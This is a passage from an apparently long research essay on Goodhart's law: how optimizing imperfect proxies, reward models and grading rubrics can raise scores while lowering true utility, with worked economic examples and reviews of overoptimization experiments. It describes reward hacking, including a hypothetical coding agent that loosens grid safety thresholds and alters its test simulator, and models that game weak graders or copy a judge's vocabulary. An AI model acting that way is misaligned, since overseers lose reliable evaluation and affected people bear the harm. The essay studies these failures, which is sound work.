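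*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) connects harm to capability in a model with no budget and no diminishing returns. An agent that knows its environment chooses the policy with the highest proxy reward. True reward always lies between −1 and 1, so the result doesn't rely on unlimited losses. The paper compares this agent with one that knows nothing about its environment or its designer's preferences. An untrained robot falls over and does little damage, whereas a very capable robot with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world to suit that goal. In another example, a coding agent manages an electricity grid and is rewarded for fewer recorded outages. A capable agent could loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and then alter the simulator that tests for blackouts, while an incompetent one would struggle to get any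 code change accepted.

They prove that a fully capable agent stays above a chosen safety threshold only if the proxy contains enough information about the designer's preferences. The minimum, in bits, is

(1/p) × D

where p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. D measures how far the threshold is above the reward expected from pursuing an arbitrary goal. When p is small, the designer has to provide for many contingencies, because any given safe outcome will probably be out of reach. They also show that an agent under limited optimization pressure can beat the uninformed one with a proxy that contains very little information.

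The requirement depends heavily on the values assumed. With a threshold of 0.5, an arbitrary-goal value of 0.01 and a p of one in a million, it is about 2.3 million bits, less than a typical photograph. Marklund and colleagues suggest that their coding agent might need millions or billions of terabytes. It would need that much only if safe outcomes were almost inconceivably rare.

Their proof also assumes that which outcomes an agent can reach is unrelated to which outcomes the designer values, and that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. A second version allows perfect generalization within groups of similar outcomes, but none between groups. Critics object that reachable states tend to be ones where valued things occur together, which these assumptions exclude. A more capable agent can reach more states, so this pattern may weaken, but how quickly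 is an empirical question. Proxies can improve too, since systems that are better at finding loopholes may also be better at learning what people want. Whether the margin closes depends on which of these two abilities, finding loopholes or learning what people want, improves faster.

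## Does it help to write every attribute, with diminishing returns, into the proxy?

If the proxy includes every attribute and gives each one diminishing returns, moderate errors in the weights do fairly little harm, though large errors can still do a lot. Including every attribute without diminishing returns may not help at all.

Suppose the department has 100 hours to split between production (x) and improvement (y). Its true utility is log x + log y, using natural logarithms, so an even split is best. The head of department maximizes the proxy 1.01x + y, which includes both attributes and weighs them almost equally. Each hour moved from improvement to production raises this proxy by 0.01, so the head puts all 100 hours into production. The result is the same as if the proxy ignored quality, and true utility falls without limit as y approaches zero.

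The 1% error in the weights matters only because the proxy is linear. If the proxy is 1.01 log x + log y, the same error leads to 50.25 hours of production, and true utility is less than 0.0001 below its maximum.

An agent that divides its time between states can jump in the same way. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can earn a large reward at a final goal, but going there commits it to spending a very long time in an unrewarding state. An intermediate goal is useful only as a step towards the final one. If the proxy mistakenly rewards the intermediate goal with even a twentieth of the final reward, the agent maximizes the proxy by staying at the intermediate goal. Its average reward is linear in the share of time it spends in each state, so a small error in the rewards can move the best plan from one extreme to another.

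Designers still have reasons to add up weighted terms. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) assumes such a sum and cites an argument that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell made in 2000. Sums are easy to compute with, and the terms themselves can have any curvature. By this argument, the head of department could keep the sum and replace x and y with their logarithms.

### Dividing a household budget

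The online series *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* works out the loss when a proxy has the right shape and the wrong weights. In its model, an agent shops for a household with a fixed budget, and the household's true utility is

c₁ log x₁ + c₂ log x₂ + … + cₖ log xₖ

where xⱼ is the amount of good j and cⱼ is its weight. Prices only add a constant to this sum, so what matters is the share of the budget that each good gets. If good j gets a share fⱼ, its marginal utility per unit of budget share is cⱼ/fⱼ. Gossen's rule requires this to be the same for every good, so the best share for each good is its weight divided by the total weight, C.

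The agent doesn't know the true weights. It maximizes a proxy of the same form with estimated weights, so it spends in proportion to its estimates. The household then loses

C × [p₁ log(p₁/q₁) + … + pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ)]

where pⱼ is the share good j should get and qⱼ is the share it does get. The sum in brackets is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the true weights from the estimated ones, after scaling both sets to add up to 1. Information theorists use it to measure how far one set of shares is from another. It is zero if the two sets are identical and positive otherwise.

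In the series' example, the true weights of two goods are 3 and 6, and the agent's estimates are 0.2 and 1.2. Both estimates are much too low, but only their ratio matters. That ratio is 1 to 6 instead of 1 to 2, so the agent spends a seventh of the budget on the first good instead of a third. The loss is 9 × 0.115, or about 1.03. The last column of the table gives the budget cut that would cause the same loss if the household divided the remaining money perfectly.

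| First good's share of the budget | True utility lost | Equivalent budget cut |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3% (the best share) | 0 | 0% |
| 14.3% | 1.03 | 11% |
| 1% | 8.1 | 60% |
| 0.1% | 15.0 | 81% |
| 0% | no limit | 100% |

Omitting the first good is the limiting case, in which its estimated weight is zero. As the weight approaches zero, the loss grows slowly, by about 7 each time the first good's share of spending falls to a tenth of its previous value. That share falls to 0.1% only if the agent thinks the second good matters about 1,000 times as much as the first. A linear proxy would do worse even with exactly the right weights, because maximizing 3x₁ + 6x₂ at equal prices means spending nothing on the first good.

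True utility can still rise and then fall as the agent increases the logarithmic proxy. If the household starts by spending 60% on the first good, true utility rises by 1.30 as this share falls to a third, then drops by 1.03 as it falls to a seventh. The proxy reaches its maximum there, so the agent stops, and the household is 0.27 better off than at the start. If the household had started with an even split, it would have ended 0.52 worse off.

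Overestimating one good can do more harm than underestimating it, because all the others get too little. Suppose ten goods matter equally and the agent misjudges the importance of one by a factor of ten. The loss is equivalent to a 13% budget cut if the agent underestimates that good, and a 34% cut if it overestimates it, since the good then takes more than half of the budget.

An agent that is unsure of the weights can maximize expected utility by using each weight's expected value. If it thinks the first good has a 10% chance of having a weight of 3 and a 90% chance of being worthless, it uses a weight of 0.3. If the second good has a weight of 6, the agent spends almost 5% of the budget on the first. Under this kind of utility, even a good that is probably worthless gets some resources, which fits Armstrong's advice to include diminishing returns in what an agent learns.

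Writing diminishing returns into the proxy can also be a mistake if true utility doesn't have them. If true utility is 3x + y and the proxy is 3 log x + log y, the department spends 75 of its 100 hours on production, and true utility is 250 instead of 300. With two attributes that take the same time per unit, this mistake never loses more than about 17% of the maximum if the weights are right. With a hundred such attributes it can lose over 80%, for example if one attribute is worth eleven times as much as each of the others, because the other 99 then take 90% of the hours.

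### When the errors are large

The series also includes a simulation of many households. It draws each household's true weights at random and multiplies each one by a random error to get the agent's estimate. At an error level of 1, about two thirds of the estimates are within a factor of 2.7 of the true weight. At a level of 3, the same proportion are within a factor of 20. Each agent uses its proxy to rank 1,000 random ways of dividing the budget, and the simulation averages true utility at each rank.

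At error level 1, average true utility rises with proxy rank throughout. It is about −50 for the option ranked 200th from the bottom and about −37 for the top option. At error level 3, it rises until about the 950th option and then drops sharply over the top 50, so a household would do better on average with the option at the 95th percentile than with the agent's top-ranked option.

This probably happens because large errors often inflate one good's weight far beyond the rest. The highest-ranked options then spend nearly everything on that good, while options a little further down leave more for the others. The drop is larger when there are few goods and when their true weights are similar. The series suggests that the drop is harder to see with many goods because hardly any of the random options come close to the best one for either the proxy or true utility.

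The agent's errors can cause large losses even when average true utility rises throughout. By the series' approximation for large numbers of goods, the average loss at error level 1 is about half the total weight, the same as from a 39% budget cut. The top-ranked option is still the best choice on average.

The average also doesn't describe individual households. For a single household and a single set of estimates, true utility usually doesn't keep rising all the way to the proxy's maximum. The average matters to someone deciding whether to use such an agent before knowing its errors. According to the series, an agent that knew how large its errors tended to be, and corrected for them, should not show the drop in true utility near that maximum. An agent that was wrong about the size of its errors might still show it.

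In both runs, the agent knows that utility is logarithmic. In another model in the series, the agent must infer the shape of true utility from a person's slightly unreliable ranking of 20 examples. True utility is a polynomial in five quantities with 1,024 coefficients, so the examples leave its shape largely undetermined. The agent's favorite of 1,000 test states ranked in the top tenth by true utility in about a quarter of the simulations and in the bottom fifth in another quarter. A random choice would land in the bottom fifth 20% of the time. With only 100 simulations, the difference between the agent and a random choice could be chance, but the proxy gives little protection against very bad choices.

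### A proxy that selects the worst point on the frontier

The simulation's results depend on how it generates the errors. The theorem by Cross and colleagues instead covers the worst case, where a proxy that increases in every attribute can select any point on the frontier, even the worst one.

Their proof starts from a chosen point on the frontier. No other feasible state has at least as much of every attribute, so the region above and to the right of the point contains no feasible states. They draw a contour line of the proxy that touches the feasible region only at that point, so every other feasible state has a lower proxy value. A continuous proxy that rises with every attribute can have such a contour, and maximizing that proxy leads to the chosen point.

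In their example, an AI agent runs a restaurant. It has accurate data on the number of meals served and on customer satisfaction, and its proxy rises with both. More expensive ingredients improve satisfaction but leave money for fewer meals. By the theorem, some proxy of this kind is highest when the agent serves as many meals as possible and gives up satisfaction completely.

Diminishing returns rule out some of these proxies. Suppose the restaurant's frontier is the quarter circle m² + s² = 100, where m is meals and s is satisfaction. Near the corner with no satisfaction, the agent can add the first bit of satisfaction while giving up almost no meals. If satisfaction has diminishing or constant returns in the proxy, that first bit raises the proxy, so the agent will provide at least a little. The agent stops at the corner only with a proxy such as m + 0.04s², in which the first bit of satisfaction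 adds almost nothing. But if the weights are bad enough, the agent may still provide very little satisfaction. Maximizing 100m + s gives a satisfaction of only 0.1.

Even this slight protection can disappear on a straight frontier. If the department with 100 hours maximizes

200 log(1 + x) + log(1 + y)

it spends all its hours on production, although the proxy includes both attributes and both have diminishing returns. The last hour of production is still worth almost 2 on this proxy, while the first hour of improvement is worth at most 1. With 200 log x + log y, improvement would get half an hour. Under the true utility log x + log y, half an hour is still far too little. True utility would be 3.9 instead of the maximum of 7.8.

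A proxy that includes every attribute is still safer than one that omits something. If a proxy omits satisfaction, maximizing it always drives satisfaction to its minimum, by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result for omitted attributes. If the proxy includes satisfaction, this can still happen, but it doesn't have to. An agent maximizing a proxy with every attribute also always ends on the frontier, so it won't waste the budget. In the restaurant, no point on the frontier is as bad as serving no meals and satisfying nobody.

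Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that such proxies exist. To estimate how likely training is to produce one, they would need a probability distribution over proxies. They consider a distribution that favors simple functions, but the resulting estimate can be arbitrarily high or low depending on the formal language used to measure simplicity.

A proxy can agree with true utility almost everywhere and still give the worst state the highest score. In one example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction. It agrees with people about three of the four possible settings, but gives the highest score to the fourth, which makes two trains crash. In a continuous world, a proxy can pass any test that allows a small rate of error and still have a narrow spike in its score at the worst state.

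A concave proxy can't have such a spike, because its graph would fall below the straight line from the spike to a good state. But to rule out spikes this way, the proxy would have to be concave in everything the agent can change. In this result, a state can be an arrangement of all the atoms in some region. There is little reason to expect value to be concave in their positions.

Diminishing returns also don't help find all the attributes, because replacing x with log x only changes how attributes already in the sum are counted. According to Neth, when people apply decision theory, a utility function broad enough to capture what they value is usually too complicated to write down and use, while one narrow enough to use is likely to leave something out.

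### Diminishing returns in rewards for language models

AI developers face a small version of this choice when they train a language model on several reward scores, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. They commonly add the scores with fixed weights. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a fixed sum can steer training towards whichever scores are easiest to raise, even if each score is valid. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the same weakness in checklists, where a response that fails a critical item can make up for the lost reward by satisfying easier ones.

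Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, tried building diminishing returns into the reward. They took the idea from the Inada conditions, which economists use to describe a well-behaved utility function. Under these conditions, marginal utility is always positive, keeps falling, approaches zero for very large amounts and grows without limit as the amount approaches zero. In the version they chose, a harmlessness score r became

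log(r + 1) if r is above 0, and 2r otherwise

A score of 3 counts as 1.39 and a score of −3 as −6. The total is the sum of this adjusted score and the unchanged helpfulness score.

They trained a small model, Gemma 2B, with this reward and had a larger model compare its responses with those of a model trained on the plain sum. Excluding ties, the model trained with this reward won 75% of the comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness.

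The logarithm contributed little. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues replaced it with a straight line, harmlessness fell slightly and helpfulness rose slightly. When they removed the double penalty for low scores, helpfulness fell severely because the model avoided answering many questions. The version without the logarithm still has a simple form of diminishing returns, since its slope drops from 2 to 1 at zero. So the experiment supports weighting bad scores more heavily, but gives little support for using a smooth curve for good ones.

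*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) also transforms each reward before adding them. The transformed sum works roughly like a logical "and", favoring responses that do well on both rewards. Models trained on it had more balanced scores than baseline models, which more often scored high on one reward and low on the other.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues' formula is a straight line below zero, so it doesn't meet the Inada condition for very small amounts. Two extra points of helpfulness still make up for one point of harm, no matter how harmful the response already is.

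## Do AI systems show the same rise and fall, and for the same reason?

Language models often show the same rise and fall, but running out of an attribute the proxy omits is at most part of the reason. In the best-understood cases, the proxy overrates some answers, and optimizing it harder selects more of them. Experiments with grading checklists fit the diminishing-returns argument more closely, because qualities on the checklist improve while others get worse.

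### The first measured curves

AI developers often train a language model on people's preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they prefer, and its score becomes the proxy. Measuring true utility as optimization increases would take a huge number of human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels. They used the gold model's score, which they could compute for any answer, as a substitute for true utility.

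They optimized each proxy in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, gradually making high-scoring answers more likely. Under both methods, the gold score rose and then fell.

They measured the amount of optimization with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which we used earlier to measure misallocated budget shares. Here it measures how far the probabilities of different answers have moved from those of the original model. If d is the square root of this divergence, two simple formulas fit the gold score well. Their constants, α and β, differ between the two methods and between proxies. Setting the slope of each formula to zero gives the turning point.

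| | Best-of-n sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold score | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Turning point | d = α/(2β) | d = e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gain at the turning point | α²/(4β) | βe^(α/β − 1) |
| Break-even point | d = α/β | d = e^(α/β) |

The break-even point is therefore always twice as far from the start as the turning point under best-of-n, and about 2.7 times as far under reinforcement learning. With best-of-n, doubling the distance takes far more answers, because d² grows only with the logarithm of n. If the gold score peaked at 100 answers per prompt, it would return to its starting value at about 5 million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. They note that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

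In reinforcement learning, α barely changed with the proxy model's size, while β fell as the model grew. Larger proxies therefore had later turning points and higher peaks. More training data also raised the gold score, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

Both formulas are strictly concave in d, so the curves look much like the department's. But many processes can produce such a curve, and Gao and colleagues had to look for the cause separately. They first ruled out plain noise, which doesn't turn gains into losses. If the proxy is true utility plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed, each extra proxy point brings on average

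variance of true utility ÷ (variance of true utility + variance of the error)

points of true utility. If the two variances are equal, that is half a point.

They suspected instead that optimization pushes answers outside the range the reward model learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length when it no longer helps. They also described this as a failure to depend on relevant features, and compared it to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. The comparison is plausible but incomplete. A reward model can be wrong about very long answers whether or not anything is scarce, and the experiments don't separately score the qualities that long answers might lack.

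### What later measurements added

Some newer methods train a language model directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds a similar rise and fall with these methods, using the share of comparisons the model wins, as judged by GPT-4, as a stand-in for true utility. The reinforcement learning formula fits these results with half the error of a quadratic in the divergence itself. But a quadratic in d fits about as well as that formula, so the exact shape of the curve is unclear from these data.

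In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran a larger version of the 2022 experiment, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and measured the highest gold score that each proxy could reach. This peak grew in line with √log M. On such a curve, achieving the same improvement again would require raising M from 300,000 to about 1.2 billion. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fits almost as well, and M would only have to reach 150 million.

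They derive this growth from a model with no budget and no omitted attributes. In the model, someone chooses among answers whose qualities are independent and normally distributed, knowing only the results of some comparisons. More comparisons make it possible to reliably identify a better answer, but the benefit grows slowly because exceptional answers are rare.

This explains the height of the peak but not the fall. In the proof that the bound is attainable, the proxy for each answer is its expected true utility given the comparisons. Maximizing such a proxy harder can't lower expected true utility, which would level off instead. It can fall only if the proxy rates some answers higher than the evidence justifies.

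### Picking overrated answers

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-n to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the person who most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the answer with the highest proxy score is often one that the proxy overrates, and having more answers to choose from makes it more likely that at least one is badly overrated.

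The winner's curse alone, like plain noise, only makes the winning answer worse than its score suggests. True utility falls only if the highest-scoring answers are worse on average than those with slightly lower scores. Khalaf and colleagues built this condition into a synthetic test. A Pythia language model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote 60,000 answers to a single prompt, and the proxy matched true utility except among the top scores, where true utility fell as the proxy rose. Expected true utility first increased with n and then dropped.

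A simplified version shows how quickly this happens. In this version, an answer's true utility equals its proxy percentile (from 0 to 1) up to 0.95, then falls in a straight line to zero over the top 5% of answers.

| Answers to choose from (n) | Chance that the winner is in the top 5% | Expected true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.48 |
| 6 | 26% | 0.72 |
| 20 | 64% | 0.58 |
| 50 | 92% | 0.34 |
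| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 0.02 |

The turning point is at six answers. With 50, the winner almost always comes from the overrated part, although 95% of the proxy's scores are exactly right. In this example, optimization changes only which answer is chosen. It doesn't use anything up or make any of the answers worse.

Khalaf and colleagues also tested proxies whose errors came from training on data. They used 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and treated scores from an established reward model as the gold standard. The proxies had 44 million parameters and were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 pairs of answers, in some runs with 25% noise in the labels. With some proxies, the gold score rose and then fell. Others disagreed with the gold score so badly that any selection using them lowered it.

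None of this explains why a high-scoring answer is bad. The reason could even be scarcity. If an answer has to be short, filling it with everything the proxy rewards may leave no room for the qualities the proxy omits. Best-of-n would then pick an answer that lacks them, much as the department ends up with thin papers. The reason is known in the synthetic test, because Khalaf and colleagues put the errors there themselves, but it is an open question for trained proxies.

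### Can true utility turn more than once?

With best-of-n, we can calculate expected true utility from the average true utility r(u) of answers at each proxy percentile u. All n answers fall below percentile u with probability uⁿ, so

f(n) = ∫₀¹ r(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du

Khalaf and colleagues' Theorem 1 states that, for best-of-n and a broader family of selection methods, expected true utility either moves in one direction throughout or has a single interior peak or low point. The theorem requires only that true utility be bounded and nonnegative.

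That is too general. Let true utility be 1 for percentiles up to 0.6 and again from 0.95 to 0.999, and 0 everywhere else. The integral then comes to

f(n) = 0.6ⁿ + 0.999ⁿ − 0.95ⁿ

| Answers to choose from (n) | Expected true utility |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 |

True utility falls to a low point near n = 5, rises to about 0.91 near n = 78, and then falls again. Slightly smoothing the sudden jumps in this example would change these figures only slightly. A proxy could produce this pattern if it scored confident nonsense above plain, correct answers, excellent answers above both, and a rare trick highest of all.

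The proof in the appendix goes wrong in one step. The slope of f at a given n is the average, over the selected answers, of

r(u) × (1/n + log u)

For any fixed n, the bracket is negative below the percentile e^(−1/n) and positive above it, so the product changes sign only once. The proof then applies a theorem by Samuel Karlin, which says that averaging a function over this kind of family of distributions can't add sign changes as n varies. But the theorem requires the function to stay the same as n varies, and here it changes, because the percentile where the bracket changes sign moves from 0.37 at n = 1 to 0.82 at n = 5 and 0.98 at n = 50. As that percentile passes through regions of good and bad answers, the slope can change sign more than once.

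We can repair the result for best-of-n by assuming that r itself has a single peak.

1. Choose any level c. Because r has one peak, r − c changes sign at most twice, and if twice, from negative to positive and back to negative.
2. This function doesn't depend on n, so Karlin's theorem applies. f − c therefore changes sign at most twice, and if twice, in the same order.
3. Suppose f fell and then rose again. With c slightly above the bottom of the dip, f − c would go from positive to negative and back to positive, which is the wrong order.

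So f has at most one peak. This argument needs a stronger condition on the selection method than the original theorem does, but best-of-n satisfies it. Unlike the theorem, it also assumes that r is quasi-concave, the same property that ruled out a second peak on the department's frontier.

Khalaf and colleagues also give a rule for predicting whether expected true utility will improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or decline from the start. The rule depends on whether true utility is rising or falling at the lowest and highest proxy percentiles, and it can be wrong because it ignores the percentiles in between. If true utility rises from 0 to 0.1 over the lowest tenth of the percentiles and then falls in a straight line to 0, the rule predicts a rise followed by a fall, but expected true utility drops from 0.050 with one answer to 0.037 with two. Best-of-n rarely picks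 the lowest-scoring answers, so their true utility has little effect on the average. Anyone with a sample of answers and both scores can instead plot average true utility against proxy percentile to see the whole curve.

### Errors that an optimizer doesn't find

Optimizing an imperfect proxy doesn't have to lower true utility. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them perfectly. Wahi also describes an automatic change to a prompt that raised a judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had the model copy the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the model's precision in identifying defects, the skill the pass rate was supposed to track, stayed the same.

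The effect of a flaw in the proxy depends on the optimizer. Suppose one answer in 10,000 exploits a flaw and gets the highest possible score. Best-of-n with 10,000 answers has a 63% chance of drawing at least one such answer, and always picks one when it does. Reinforcement learning may barely respond to the same flaw. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) study policy gradient methods, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models. They prove, in a simplified model with a single prompt, that errors on sufficiently improbable answers barely change the outcome, because an answer's influence on training is proportional to its probability. The guarantee weakens exponentially with training time, so it provides little assurance for very long runs.

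Some proxy errors help training. In the same model, training can stall for a long time on mediocre answers that are more probable than the best one. A proxy that wrongly gives those answers a low score can steer training past them, and true utility then rises faster than if training used true utility directly. Two optimizers with the same proxy and the same starting model can therefore produce different curves, and the difference could not be predicted from the proxy's average accuracy or its list of attributes.

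### A linear reward and a turn in the path

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, found that true utility can rise and then fall even when it is exactly linear. They studied agents that move between a finite number of states and earn a reward for each action in each state. An agent's expected total reward is the sum of these rewards, each multiplied by how often the agent takes that action in that state, with later visits counting less. The possible combinations of these frequencies form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and straight edges.

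The optimizer starts inside this shape and moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the angle between the true reward and the proxy is less than 90 degrees, true utility rises at first. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and follow it. True utility may fall in the new direction even though the proxy still rises.

For example, an agent might divide its time between three rooms, A, B and C. The proxy rewards for time in these rooms are 1, 0.8 and 0, while the true rewards are 0.5, 1 and 0.

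| Point on the path | Time in A | Time in B | Time in C | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| No time left in C | 5/9 | 4/9 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| End state | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

At first, the agent takes time from the worthless room C and spends more time in both of the others. Once that time runs out, it can raise the proxy only by moving time from B to A, and each hour moved loses twice as much true utility in B as it gains in A. The value of an hour in each room stays constant, so returns don't diminish. As in the department with wasted hours, the early gain comes from slack. The proxy also omits nothing valuable. It rewards time in B, but too little relative to A.

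Karwowski and colleagues tested how often this happens in small artificial worlds, including grids, trees and random networks of states. They drew a true reward and a second reward at random, and made proxies by blending the two in different proportions. True utility rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 data points. The figure depends on which worlds and proxies they sampled, so it is weak evidence of how often deployed systems would do the same. A drop was less likely when the proxy pointed in nearly the same direction as the true reward. It became more likely as optimization continued, because each new face turns the path further from the proxy's own direction.

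### Graded and ungraded qualities

Unlike these experiments, training with rubrics shows which qualities an optimized model loses, because a rubric lists exactly what earns a reward. A grading model checks an answer against the rubric's criteria, and the proxy is the weighted share of criteria the answer meets.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways such a proxy can go wrong. The grader may accept answers that don't meet a criterion, or the rubric may omit something important. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on medical and scientific questions, once with a weak grader and once with a strong one, using the same rubrics and training settings. The weak grader agreed with a panel of three leading models on 76–82% of criteria, and the strong one on 92%.

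They also tested the medical models on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. With the weak grader, the score peaked after 200 training steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong grader, the score was still rising at the end of training. The turning point disappeared even though the criteria were the same, so errors by the grader must have played a large part in this rise and fall.

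With the weak grader, grading errors also made up a larger share of newly credited criteria as training went on. The whole panel rejected 39% of the newly credited medical criteria at first and 65% later. The most common error was giving credit when a response met only one of a criterion's two requirements. With the strong grader, the share of medical criteria rejected stayed between 15% and 21%.

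A better grader didn't solve the second problem. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare medical answers the model gave before and after it was trained with the strong grader. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. Ratings of separate qualities on a seven-point scale show where the two verdicts differ.

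| Quality | Change in rating after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, and less than 9% on errors or unwanted content. So the quality with most of the weight in the proxy improved, while those with little weight got worse. Of all the experiments, this one looks most like the case where optimizing a proxy drains the attributes it omits.

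The trade-off could come from answer length. A longer answer covers more criteria, but it takes more of the reader's attention and contains more claims that could be false. Trained models did write longer answers with more incorrect claims, although Mahmoud and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational. We also can't tell from a change between the start and end of training whether each further loss of conciseness did more harm than the one before, or whether overall quality ever rose.

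Comparing the two graders gives a rough idea of how much each problem contributes. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak grader and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Better grading therefore removed more than half of the decline in medicine and about four fifths of it in science. Omission could explain at most roughly what remains, since the strong grader also makes mistakes. These figures come from one training run per setting, so repeating the experiment could change them.

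*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a larger split between graded and ungraded performance. In a 4-billion-parameter model trained on medical rubrics, coverage of the kind of criteria used for grading rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while the score on physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The physician-written criteria test whether the answer gets the key decision right for the user, for instance by stating an emergency referral clearly.

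Omission can't be the whole reason here either, because the loss shrank when only the method of combining the criteria changed. When the same criteria were grouped and an answer had to meet every criterion in a group to earn credit for it, the physicians' score ended at 34.9 instead of 26.0. Judging the whole list at once gave a final score of 36.7. Under the plain sum, naming one more relevant item raised the reward by 7.3 points on average, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. The proxy did count the key advice but gave it far too little weight, which is the earlier problem of a linear proxy with bad weights.

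Lost conciseness alone doesn't explain the drop. When the researchers halved the limit on answer length, answers became 42% shorter, but the physicians' score was still only 27.1. There was still some trade-off with ungraded qualities. In all four fields tested, adding correct but unrequested material raised the reward by 11 to 23 points and lowered a separate score for avoiding redundancy by 25 to 38. The trade-off wasn't always harmful overall, since appropriateness scores fell in medicine, science and dialogue but rose by 16 points in writing. The researchers don't settle why, but they suggest that models may work extra material into the writing instead of appending it.

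The timing of the losses doesn't fit an explanation based on diminishing returns well. If each unit taken from an omitted attribute lowers utility more than the last, the losses should start small and grow. But in a further set of medical runs, the physicians' score fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 training steps, and then to 23.8 over the remaining 250. Training steps don't all change the proxy by the same amount, though, and a model may change fastest at the beginning, so the timing alone doesn't rule out that explanation.

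### Telling the mechanisms apart

The mechanisms differ in what they need.

| Mechanism | What happens beyond the turning point | Needs limited resources | Needs diminishing returns or rising costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draining an omitted attribute | Each unit taken from it is worth more than what the proxy gains | Yes | Usually |
| Picking overrated answers | The highest-scoring answers are worse than those just below them | No | No |
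| Turning at a boundary | The optimizer has used up worthless activities and takes time from valuable ones | Yes | No |

Making the proxy more accurate without changing what it counts can separate draining from overrating. If the proxy leaves out an attribute, optimizing it still drains that attribute, even when everything the proxy counts is scored perfectly. If grading errors cause the fall, it should shrink or disappear as the proxy becomes more accurate. Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison of two graders is the cleanest such test, and it suggests that both causes contribute. The larger reward models in the 2022 experiments don't separate the two, because a larger model may score the same qualities more accurately or respond to new ones.

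Another test uses the best-case curve, which gives the highest true utility available at each proxy score. If scarcity forces true utility down, no answer can have both a very high proxy score and high true utility. If the proxy merely overrates some answers, some of the top scorers may still be good. Khalaf and colleagues' data would allow a direct check, because they include both scores for each of 12,600 answers per prompt. Finding good answers among the top scorers would show that scarcity isn't forcing the decline. Finding none would be harder to interpret, because a proxy can also overrate every answer near the top, as in the synthetic test.

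Changing the budget would also help distinguish the two causes. If true utility falls because resources run out, allowing longer answers or more computing time to write them should move the turning point to a higher proxy score. A larger budget would have no such direct effect if the cause is a reward model that misjudges certain phrases.

The evidence from starting points is weaker. Under scarcity, a better start leaves less to gain and brings the turning point closer, as with the well-run department. Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger model began with a higher gold score and gained less, as expected under scarcity, but both peaked at almost the same divergence. Divergence measures changes in the probabilities of answers, not resources taken from any quality, so the matching peaks are only weak evidence against scarcity.

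The shape of the fall in true utility would help to identify diminishing returns as the cause. Along one face of Karwowski and colleagues' polytope, each further proxy point lowers true utility by the same amount. Under strict concavity on a straight frontier, each lowers it by more than the last. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to record graded and ungraded qualities at equal steps of the proxy score throughout training. The ratings of completeness, correctness, relevance and conciseness compare only the original model with a trained one. Mahmoud and colleagues already evaluate their models every 25 steps, and rating the same qualities at each of those points would show whether gains in completeness at first outweighed the losses in other qualities, and when they stopped doing so.

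## Can optimization be stopped at the turning point?

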